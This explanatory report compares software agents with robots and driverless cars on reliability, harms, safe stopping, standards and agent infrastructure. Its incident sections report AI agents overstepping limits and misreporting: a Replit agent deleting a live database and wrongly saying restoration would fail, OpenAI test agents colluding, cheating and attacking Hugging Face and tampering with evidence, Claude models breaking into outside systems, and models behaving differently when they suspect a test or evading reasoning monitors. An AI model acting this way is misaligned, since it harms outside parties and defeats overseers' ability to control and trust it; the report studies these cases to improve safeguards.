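### Humanoids in warehouses, factories and homes

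The humanoid maker Figure livestreamed the 24-hour sorting run as a demonstration. Three robots took turns, and the original goal was eight hours, according to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots complete 24-hour nonstop sorting run*. Each robot worked for three or four hours until its battery ran low, and a robot with a problem walked off for maintenance while another took over, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI’s Humanoids Run 24+ Hours Autonomously in Livestreamed Warehouse Test*.

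Figure says nobody controlled the robots remotely. Particle.news reports that they handled over 28,000 packages, or about one every three seconds, which the company's chief executive called close to human speed. At that pace, even a 1% failure rate would produce about 280 failures a day. If a robot got stuck, the system reset it automatically, which would not count as an intervention under Tommoro's definition.

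The run is therefore good evidence of endurance on one simple, repetitive job, but weaker evidence about warehouse work in general, where items, containers and instructions vary. Viewers of earlier streams also saw brief pauses and some movements slower than a person's.

Figure's dishwasher demonstration in January 2026 was more varied but much shorter. The robot performed 61 separate actions in four minutes, as Ngo reported in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (2026). A robot that gets each action right 99% of the time would complete all 61 in 54% of its attempts, so one successful video can't show that the robot does the dishes reliably.

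Newman similarly notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene that avoids whatever the robot can't yet handle, and that editing can make the robot look faster than it is. Such selection is harder at public competitions. At a recent one for humanoids, Newman saw impressive feats and many spectacular failures.

The table separates demonstrations and trials from work for customers. All the figures come from the companies involved.

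| Robot and job | Length of run | Human help | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure humanoids, sorting packages | Over 24 hours, in turns | None | Livestreamed demonstration |
| Figure humanoid, dishwasher | 4 minutes | None | Video demonstration |
| Physical Intelligence robot, espresso | 18 hours | None for hours at a time | Company trial |
| Ultra robot, packing orders | One shift | Remote staff; 96.4% autonomous | Customer orders |
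| Weave robot, folding laundry | Ongoing service | Remote specialists correct folds | Customer laundry |

The robots in regular paid service are the ones with remote staff to help them. Customers need every order to be right, so a person has to handle the last few per cent that the robots can't. A demonstration can tolerate a dropped package, so needing remote staff doesn't make the paid robots worse than the demonstration ones.

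Weave is building robots for homes, but a laundromat is an easier place to start because the job stays the same. A home robot that clears tables, folds clothes and loads a dishwasher will meet each situation less often, so it has fewer chances to learn from its failures.

### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the most mature embodied systems that work among the public. Waymo's safety researchers compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving death or suspected serious injury.

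A crash rate doesn't measure how long a car drives between human interventions. When a Waymo car can't determine how to proceed, remote staff can respond to its request for guidance, but the car still drives itself. Waymo's safety record therefore reflects both the cars and the remote staff. A car could have an excellent record and still request help often, as long as it stops safely while it waits.

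Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, by contrast, has mostly run with a driver who must be ready to take over. Its record shows how far a car goes before the driver needs to act, which makes it more like the measures used for robots. METR used this record to compare driving with other kinds of work.

### How the horizons compare

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time horizon to tasks beyond software. The best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, in which an agent works through a screen or web page, were growing at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a software horizon of 100 minutes would correspond to a computer-use horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes.

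The average time between failures for Tesla's driving software doubled only about once every 20 months. METR used a separate method for driving because this average is already a suitable measure of it. The estimate covers one company's cars, so it can't be generalized to all driverless cars.

The best software horizon has since grown from about one hour to about 40. If Tesla kept improving at the same rate over those nearly two years, its time between failures only about doubled, and the gap between driving and software would be about 20 times as wide as it was.

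Computer use has clearly improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But those minutes are the agent's working time, and METR used the original OSWorld, so the scores can't show whether computer use has caught up with software or only improved at the same rate.

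METR's comparison did not include robots that handle objects, and nobody has published a comparable time horizon for them. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented tasks lasting more than ten minutes as an advance, made possible by giving its models a memory. Most robot benchmarks consist of single short tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* found no benchmark that tests linked jobs with shared deadlines, or a role that lasts for days.

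Elapsed time alone understates the gap between robots and software agents. Claude Code's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, less than Habilis-β's time between interventions. But a coding agent usually stops because it has finished or has a question, and in 45 seconds it may have done work that would take a person much longer. Habilis-β stopped because it had failed, and robots are often slower than people. A fair comparison would measure both by how long the work takes a person and report human help separately.

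### Four advantages that software has

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes software agents' success to four conditions that hold in software but are weaker in physical work: the agent can read and change its surroundings directly, results are easy to check, data is plentiful, and environments are easy to copy and reset.

A robot's cameras show only part of a room, and they can't show an object's weight, its friction or the force of a grip. Computer use gives some idea of how much direct access matters, because it replaces text with images and clicks but keeps most of software's other advantages. METR cites a finding that 75% of failures on the original OSWorld involved inaccurate mouse clicks, which is consistent with indirect access limiting agents. However, agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying text, so the interface can't be the whole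 reason for their short horizons.

A robot's work is also harder to check than a software agent's. Like the judge in Thea, models that assess robots from images tend to err by reporting success when the robot has failed. When developers stopped telling two robot systems whether they had succeeded, average scores fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1, because the systems had to decide when to stop.

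A stricter failure detector can raise more false alarms. If the robot stops and resets at each one, it loses some of the time that early stopping saves. One analysis found that even an otherwise ideal detector would do more harm than good if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0–3.3% of cases.

Training data for software agents has built up over decades. OpenAI's original Codex model learned from 54 million public code repositories. DROID, a well-known robot dataset, has 76,000 recordings with about 350 hours of activity. It took 50 people on three continents a year to collect, which comes to about seven hours of recordings per person. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes the cost of collecting robot data as a bottleneck for reliable robots.

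A developer can run thousands of copies of a software environment at once and restore each one after a mistake. Gao and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* that physical attempts take time, energy and equipment, and often a person to supervise them and tidy up. Tommoro's robot needed 26 interventions in one hour, and at that rate 1,000 hours of practice would require 26,000.

Physical work adds further difficulties, such as a world that keeps moving while a model deliberates. On one set of hard simulated city routes, models completed about the same share of routes when the world kept moving as when it paused for them, but they had 12 times as many collisions. The share of routes completed safely fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

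A robot's body also changes as it works. Its motors heat up over hours and then respond more weakly to the same command. In simulation, researchers altered only hardware and setup, such as the camera mounting, calibration and gripper pads. At the most severe setting, the success rate of eight vision-language-action models fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. Such changes can make a robot fail in the afternoon after passing its tests in the morning, a problem with no equivalent for coding agents.

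The four conditions are a persuasive explanation of why robots trail software agents, but it is hard to tell how much each one contributes because robots lack all four at once. Astra's results suggest that, for deciding where to move, the scarcity of robot data matters less than many researchers assumed. Astra outperformed models trained on such data on several benchmarks without training for those tasks. Precise handling and contact-heavy tasks remain among its weakest areas.

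### Hands and touch

Newman ranks hands high among the reasons robotics is hard. A human hand can bend in roughly two dozen ways and has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it on a single feature, such as the number of movable joints, but none combines its flexibility, sensitivity, strength and durability. Companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robotic fingertip, but those sensors don't survive heavy use.

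In an example from Scientific American, a person can find one shirt in a full gym bag by feel, but most robots would have to unpack the bag so that their cameras could see the shirt. Touch also helps with the half-full glass on the table. People feel their grip slipping and correct it within tens of milliseconds, while a robot without touch has to wait until the slip is visible. Habilis-β has no sense of touch, and Tommoro lists adding one among its next steps.

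Even with better hands, a robot would still have to control them. Folding a shirt or tightening a bolt in a narrow space requires a sequence of joint positions that changes whenever the material shifts. Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, traces this control problem to work on a robot arm and hand in 1961.

### Can simulation, deployment and more data close the gap?

Simulation gives robots much of the speed and scale that software agents have in training. With thousands of simulated robots training in parallel, a four-legged robot can learn to walk over uneven ground in about 20 minutes. An article in The Robot Report argues that this success has extended to running and backflips but not to skilled handwork.

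Human video shows plenty of handwork but not the exact motions behind it, a problem Physical Intelligence has partly solved. Once a model had learned from enough varied robot data, adding human video roughly doubled its results in situations that only the human video covered, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. Human video can therefore add to robot data but has not replaced it.

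Robots deployed for paid work also produce training data. Tesla trains its driving software on recordings from its customers' cars, and Weave halved its interventions, which shows that the method can also work for robots. Remote operators let companies deploy robots early, because they keep the service acceptable while the robots are still unreliable. Their corrections also provide training examples for situations the robots couldn't handle.

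This method becomes slower as a robot improves, because failures become rarer and examples of those that remain take longer to collect. A robot that makes 60 picks an hour will fail 100 times in about 17 hours if its failure rate is 10%, but in about 1,700 hours if the rate is 0.1%. A large fleet can collect examples faster if its robots do similar work.

Rodney Brooks, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations to work 99.9% of the time, and ten more years for each further nine. Each nine requires a tenfold improvement, which takes about five and a half years at Tesla's rate of 0.6 doublings a year. Software horizons double every 3.6 months, so they grow tenfold in about a year.

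Playground draws a far more optimistic conclusion from recent benchmarks. It measures progress by the odds that the best model outscores π0, a leading model from October 2024, on the same test. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years and then about every five weeks from September 2026. In August, the best model succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on a quarter of the tasks in five benchmarks. By November, the best model did so on 43%.

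If that pace continued for a year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, up from one in ten. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter. The slower forecast seems more reliable, because the faster one extrapolates from only three months of data and most of the jump came from two models released eight days apart.

Playground and Brooks forecast different achievements. A model that completes nine in ten hard tasks would be a remarkable advance, but at 60 attempts an hour it would still fail every ten minutes on average. Brooks's timetable covers the later improvement from 90% to 99.9% and beyond. Past forecasts were too optimistic, which is another reason for caution. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) recall a 1983 prediction that a real market for personal robots was ten years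 away, and a South Korean minister's 2005 forecast that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. They still think the evidence for general-purpose robots is now mounting.

### Does understanding require a body?

An older argument holds that a system can understand the world only by living in it with a body, so the word "heavy" means little to something that has never lifted anything. Astra's success without robot-specific training counts against the strong version of this argument, since text and images evidently taught it a good deal about how objects behave. That doesn't settle the question, because a defender can reply that moving objects successfully doesn't require understanding. A weaker version, that text and images teach a model much less about its own body than about its surroundings, has more support and matters more for how long a robot can work alone. In HumanCLAW,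 a test in which language models direct a simulated humanoid through houses, the best of nine models found the target in 64.9% of attempts but completed the task in only 16.8%, and the failures came from losing track of the robot's own body.

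## What harm can each kind of agent do, and how is it stopped?

A software agent can repeat an error on many computers within minutes, but people can often restore what it changed. A robot's error usually stays in one room but can permanently injure someone, so neither kind of agent is safer in every respect.

| | Software agent | Embodied system |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Lost data, stolen credentials or money; injury only indirectly, for example through a hospital's computers | Broken objects, injury or death |
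| Speed | Thousands of actions in a weekend | Few actions, but one can injure in a fraction of a second |
| Spread | Any computer the agent can reach | People and objects within reach, unless many machines share a fault |
| Reversibility | Good for deleted data with a backup, poor for leaked data | Poor for injuries and breakages |
| What a stop does | Ends the agent's actions but leaves their effects | May cause harm itself |

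A language-model agent that directs robots combines both columns, since one faulty instruction could reach a whole fleet.

### Mistakes, overstepping and misuse

Agents can cause harm in three ways, which call for different remedies. A mistake is an error within the job the agent was given, such as choosing a day when nobody can sign for the parcel. Overstepping means going beyond the instructions or permissions, such as submitting a request when the user asked only for the delivery date. Misuse is harm that a person intends, such as having an agent divert other people's parcels.

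Better models and more checking reduce mistakes. Overstepping calls for limits that hold even when the agent ignores its instructions, and misuse calls for limits on what users can ask for. Real incidents often fall into more than one of these categories.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the project was under a freeze on all changes and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent violated those instructions, and nothing prevented the command from running.

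The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently. The agent also described its behaviour as panic. That is poor evidence of the cause, because a model's account of its past actions is only more generated text, and this model had just been wrong about the database.

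Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, a better restore function and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most important change because it protects live data even if an agent ignores a freeze.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, grew out of a security test at OpenAI. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

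Some of the tasks were impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which let the group do things no single agent could have done.

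The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already obtained the answers by cheating, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents overstepped, because no person had directed them to attack Hugging Face and some of them noted in their reasoning that the company was outside their task. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Software agents can therefore pass goals as well as methods to each other.

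Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the credentials, but these repairs could not undo all the harm. OpenAI found that some of its agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. Others may have downloaded that data, so nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

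Overstepping can look like misuse to a victim. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and reported the intrusion to the police and other authorities as an attack. Safeguards against misuse also hindered the response, because commercial models' filters could not tell a defender from an attacker and the models refused to analyse the attack records. Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers instead.

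OpenAI was slow to recognise the problem. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July. That day, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

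OpenAI then began stopping the test runs, locked away the main model involved and delayed some training. It disclosed its role on 21 July.

The METR investigation is strong evidence about the overall pattern but weaker evidence about the details. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Some agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, a recorded command differed from the one that ran, although all the tampering the investigators saw was small in scale. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

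### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The company found a fourth incident in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic describes what each model did:

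| Model | Harm | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Mistook the internet for a replica, then stopped on finding that it was real |
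| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Had been unable to abort its task |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further analysis, it also blamed two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm to finish a task).

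The change of view rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue after seeing clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Opus 4.7's error was therefore closer to a mistake about permission, while Mythos 5 more clearly overstepped. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

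The Mythos 5 incident also shows how quickly software errors spread. Automated scanners removed the malicious package after an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it (Willison, 2026). Removing the package prevented new infections but couldn't take back the credentials the model had obtained.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations and arranged for METR to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new monitor for its tests that blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also ran its monitors on the old transcripts, and the new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

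Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins, but the Replit agent overstepped while doing an ordinary programming job. An agent can overstep even on a harmless task if it has access to something valuable and finds a reason to continue.

### What a score of zero can't show

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none.

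That is a large improvement, but a score of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. By the $3/n$ rule used earlier for reliability, even a system with no failures in 1,000 independent runs could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, 60 of 20,000 agents would overstep. At OpenAI, a single agent's message board drew in hundreds of others.

The test was also modelled on an incident that had already happened. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the faults in its models because no test had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the environment was real. The next incident may involve another combination that nobody has tested.

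Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In a simulated replication of its incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for two newer models. Whenever the newer models caused harm in the simulated Mythos 5 scenario, they first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how well the result predicts behaviour on real systems. A low rate of harm in a test could also understate the risk, because a model might stay within its limits only when it expects someone to be checking.

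OpenAI also tested Astra on computer tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. Astra scored 2.4% and Sol scored 22%, where lower is better. However, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, so it may be harder to find out why Astra stays within its limits or to notice when it is about to exceed them.

### Collisions, crushing and falls

A robot can hurt someone without any access to computers or money. The energy of a moving arm is

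$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where $m$ is the moving mass and $v$ its speed. If the moving mass is 5 kilograms, the energy is about 0.6 joules at half a metre per second and 10 joules at two metres per second. Slowing a robot down near people therefore makes a collision much milder, at the cost of fewer tasks per hour.

Low speed gives less protection against crushing. An arm that traps a hand against a table can keep pressing, and the force then depends on the strength of its motors. Robots that work close to people need a limit on force as well as speed, and a way to release someone who is trapped.

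These limits can't depend only on the model that plans the movement. In the earlier example, a robot arm could travel 35 centimetres before new camera images changed its path. A separate controller has to react to contact much sooner.

A falling robot usually has far more energy than a moving arm. If a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases up to

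$$mgh = 60 \times 9.8 \times 0.9 \approx 530 \text{ joules}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $h$ the height. That is over 50 times the energy of the faster arm. Not all of it would go into a person underneath, but a fall onto a small child could be very serious. Even a fall that hurts nobody may break the robot or the thing it was carrying, and Gao and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* that a failure can leave a robot unable to continue its original plan.

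### Unsafe ways to follow an instruction

A robot can move gently and still do something dangerous. If told to clear the table, it might put a glass at the edge of a shelf above a cot or store bleach beside the drinks. A force sensor wouldn't register either error, because detecting them requires information about the objects and people involved, such as what bleach is and who might drink it.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests this kind of physical common sense. Models read descriptions of situations, some based on hospital records of real injuries, and must identify which actions would be unsafe. A later version adds videos of accidents about to happen and tests whether a model stays within physical limits, such as the maximum weight a robot may lift.

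Such tests can reveal dangerous gaps in a model's knowledge before it controls anything. But a good score shows only that the model recognises a hazard. The robot also has to detect the hazard with its cameras, and its planner has to pass the warning to the controller in time.

Misuse is possible with robots too, and researchers have talked robots controlled by language models into harmful acts.

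### Privacy and hijacked machines

A home robot needs cameras, and harm from its recordings can spread like a software error. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that private images from test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media. The machines had sent the images to a company whose workers labelled them for training. Remote operators who help a stuck robot create a similar risk because they can see into the home.

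Someone who takes over a robot gains a moving camera and, if the robot is strong enough, a way to injure people. In 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American homes and shouted abuse through their speakers. The following year, security researchers reported a flaw in several Unitree robots that could let one compromised machine infect others nearby. Physical harm therefore stays local only if one robot's failure doesn't spread to others.

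*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity. But physical safety depends on cybersecurity if an intruder can change the software that enforces a robot's force limits.

### Why stopping is different for each machine

A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without causing harm. Being switched off is a safe state for most software agents, but not for many embodied systems.

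| System | What an immediate halt does | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Software agent | Prevents new actions | Halted, with its access withdrawn |
| Robot arm on a fixed base | Holds the arm still, possibly with someone trapped | Still, with nobody trapped and nothing about to fall |
| Driverless car | Leaves it standing in traffic | Parked out of traffic |
| Two-legged robot | Makes it fall if the power goes off | Sitting, crouching or held by a support |

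OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts model output on the company's research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also halt if the stop system fails. This default is sensible for software because a halted model does nothing, but if it cut power to a fleet of humanoid robots, they would all fall over whenever their control centre failed.

Stopping a software agent doesn't undo what it has already done. A program it has installed on another computer may keep running, and a half-finished database update may leave the records inconsistent. People also have to cancel the agent's credentials and look for anything it left behind.

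Noticing a problem usually takes longer than stopping the agent. Hugging Face recorded over 17,000 events in an attack that ran over a weekend. If they were spread evenly over two days, one occurred about every ten seconds, so three or four more would occur during a 35-second halt. OpenAI's own alert came eight days after the main attack began.

An agent also needs an acceptable way to stop a task. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after it could not abort its task, and OpenAI lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among the causes of the Hugging Face break-in. A scaffold that lets an agent report a task as impossible could reduce the pressure to look for forbidden solutions.

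A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about two seconds and 14 metres to stop. It may then be blocking a lane, so driverless cars try to pull over or park instead. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a car should reach. A Level 4 car must be able to reach it without a human driver.

Moving to a safer place can be the wrong action. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Pulling over is a good rule after many minor collisions, but the car had failed to recognise that a person was underneath it. Waymo's much lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers shows that driverless cars can be safe on average, but a safe response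 to each emergency still depends on whether the car correctly detects what is around it.

A two-legged robot has even less time. If the humanoid in the earlier calculation loses power while leaning five degrees, it hits the floor in about a second. To stop safely, it has to keep its balance while it crouches, sits or reaches a support. The controller, sensors and motors must keep working during the stop, even though a fault in one of them may be the reason for stopping.

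An emergency stop button on such a robot therefore involves a compromise. Cutting the power at once protects someone caught in the robot's arms but may drop it on them. A controlled descent avoids the fall but keeps a possibly faulty machine powered for longer. The better option depends on the emergency, and the person pressing the button may not have time to choose.

### Which standards apply to which robot

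Safety standards for robots depend on where the machine works and how it moves. They are normally voluntary, but laws and contracts can refer to them.

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished installation, from design to dismantling. The 2025 revision made the functional-safety requirements more explicit, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Functional safety concerns the parts that must work to prevent harm, such as an emergency stop.

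ISO 13482 covers service robots used at home and at work, but not those used in industry or medicine. The current edition dates from 2014. A replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft bases its requirements on the conditions under which people and robots touch.

These standards left a gap for balancing robots in factories, even though such robots were already in use. In a 2025 proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, explained that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. A third standard, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance themselves.

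The standard meant to fill this gap, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft in June 2026. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it doesn't cover robots whose speed and direction a remote operator fully controls. DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a planned European standard too.

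A humanoid that folds laundry in a home would fall outside that standard even once it is published. ISO refers non-industrial robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards were designed for static, isolated machines and overlook balance and untrained users. The newer drafts address part of this criticism, but untrained users at home remain harder to account for.

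China is preparing rules for humanoids. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an August draft that sets a target date of 2028 and includes methods for grading the robots' capabilities. On 2 December the industry ministry went further, announcing a consultation on plans for mandatory standards. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that one would cover ethics and privacy, and eight others would cover matters such as electrical and mechanical safety.

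The ethics standard would require humanoids to protect private scenes automatically, delete data within set periods and permanently destroy all data when the machine is scrapped. A robot would also have to keep reminding people that it is a robot and ask before intimate physical contact. These requirements come from plans for standards and are not yet in force.

### Do the rules assume predictable machines?

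The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces its 2006 machinery directive in January 2027. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* lists both laws as related to the service-robot standard. Unlike the directive, the regulation expressly addresses machines whose behaviour develops through machine learning. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety components whose behaviour develops this way. The control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

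A manufacturer can define a task and a movement space for an arm that welds one type of car door, but this is much harder for a home robot that accepts any request in ordinary language. The draft standard for balancing robots raises a similar difficulty. It covers intended use and misuse the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, while the selling point of a general-purpose robot is that its owner can think of new uses.

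However, the rules don't require every part of the robot to be predictable. A manufacturer can put a simple safety controller between the model and the motors, with fixed limits on speed, force and distance from people. Engineers can test that controller thoroughly even if nobody can predict which commands the model will send. This is the most convincing way to make language-model robots meet the existing standards, and it should work well against hard collisions.

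A safety controller works less well for balancing robots, because it can't just switch off the motors. It also can't recognise a harmful act that stays within every limit. For example, a robot could hand a child the wrong medicine while moving slowly, gently and within its permitted space.

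## What has to be built around an agent before it can be left alone?

An agent that works alone needs several things outside the model, including a place to practise, limits it can't change, a record of its actions and a person to turn to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares these things to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer in ways that driver training can't. The paper covers software agents, but most of the functions it describes have a counterpart in physical systems.

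| Function | Software agent | Embodied system |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Sandbox | Simulator, then a fenced test cell |
| Action | Tool interfaces | Robot drivers |
| Limits | Permissions, spending caps | Limits on speed, force and area |
| Identity | Credentials | Serial number, registration plate |
| Records | Log of tool calls | Log plus sensor recordings |
| Undoing | Version control, backups | Mostly nothing |
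| Human help | Approval queue | Remote operator |

A company can build permissions and backups for its own use. Credentials are harder to introduce, because they help only if other organisations recognise them.

### Practising and acting

A coding agent's sandbox can run the same compiler and tests the agent will use at work, but a robot's simulator only approximates a kitchen. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, simulators reproduce the motion of rigid objects well but have only begun to cover soft objects and liquids. A robot could therefore practise with bowls in simulation long before it could do so with a half-full glass.

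After that it needs a test cell, a closed-off area with a real robot. The same review recommends that such trials have, at minimum, a fixed time limit, an operator at the emergency stop throughout, and a person who judges success from the physical result.

To act, a software agent needs tools it can call. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, lets a supplier describe a tool's purpose and inputs once, so any compatible scaffold can use it. Other standards cover payments, identity and messages between agents. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) describes them as still competing for adoption.

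A robot driver, the software that turns commands into motor signals, needs a fuller description. "Move to 0.4" is meaningless without a unit and a point to measure from. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes an "execution contract" that specifies these, along with what must be true before the command runs, what effect to expect and what happens if someone cancels it. If a user changes their mind about which cup they want, the robot may already have lifted the wrong one. Before sending another command, the scaffold has to confirm that the arm has stopped and is holding the cup safely.

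### Scoped permissions

A permission should hold even when the model is wrong, so something other than the model has to enforce it. Suppose the parcel agent needs to search the user's email. The user logs in with the email provider and allows the agent to read messages. The provider then issues an access token, a secret string that is tied to that user, program and permission and has an expiry time. OAuth is the usual standard for this.

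The scaffold attaches the token to each search, so the model never needs to see it. If the model tries to delete a message, the provider checks the request against the token's permission and refuses it. The user can cancel the token at any time without changing their password.

For the whole errand, the permissions might look like this:

| Service | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
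| Email | Read messages | Send or delete them |
| Calendar | See which hours are free | Change appointments |
| Parcel carrier | Submit one redelivery request | Return the parcel to the sender |
| Payment | Do nothing | Spend anything |

The weak point is the carrier, which may not offer a permission that narrow. Without one, the agent has to log in as the user and can then do everything the user can. The scaffold may be able to block the return form, but the block may fail when the carrier redesigns its website. Even with a narrow permission, the agent can choose the wrong day.

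An agent that can make purchases needs a spending cap. Meta's Muse agent, for example, uses single-use cards that limit it to an approved purchase. Computing costs need a cap too, because an agent stuck in a loop keeps using the model. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that 12 had no usage monitoring or only notified users once they reached a limit, according to beSpacific's *MIT – AI agents are fast, loose and out of control*.

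A robot's safety controller blocks excessive speed much as the email provider blocks a deletion, but the right speed limit depends on the surroundings. Two metres per second may be fine in an empty room and dangerous beside a child, so the controller also needs sensors that can detect the child.

### Who answers for an agent?

An agent is not a legal entity, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means verifying the identity of that person or company and linking it to the agent or its actions. The link does not have to be public. Anyone can read a car's registration plate, but only some authorities can look up the owner, and a trusted intermediary could hold agents' records in the same way.

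Another proposal is to give an ID to each agent instance, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. An OAuth token can't replace this ID because it works with only one service. It can't connect what an agent did at a bank with what it did at a shop, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it.

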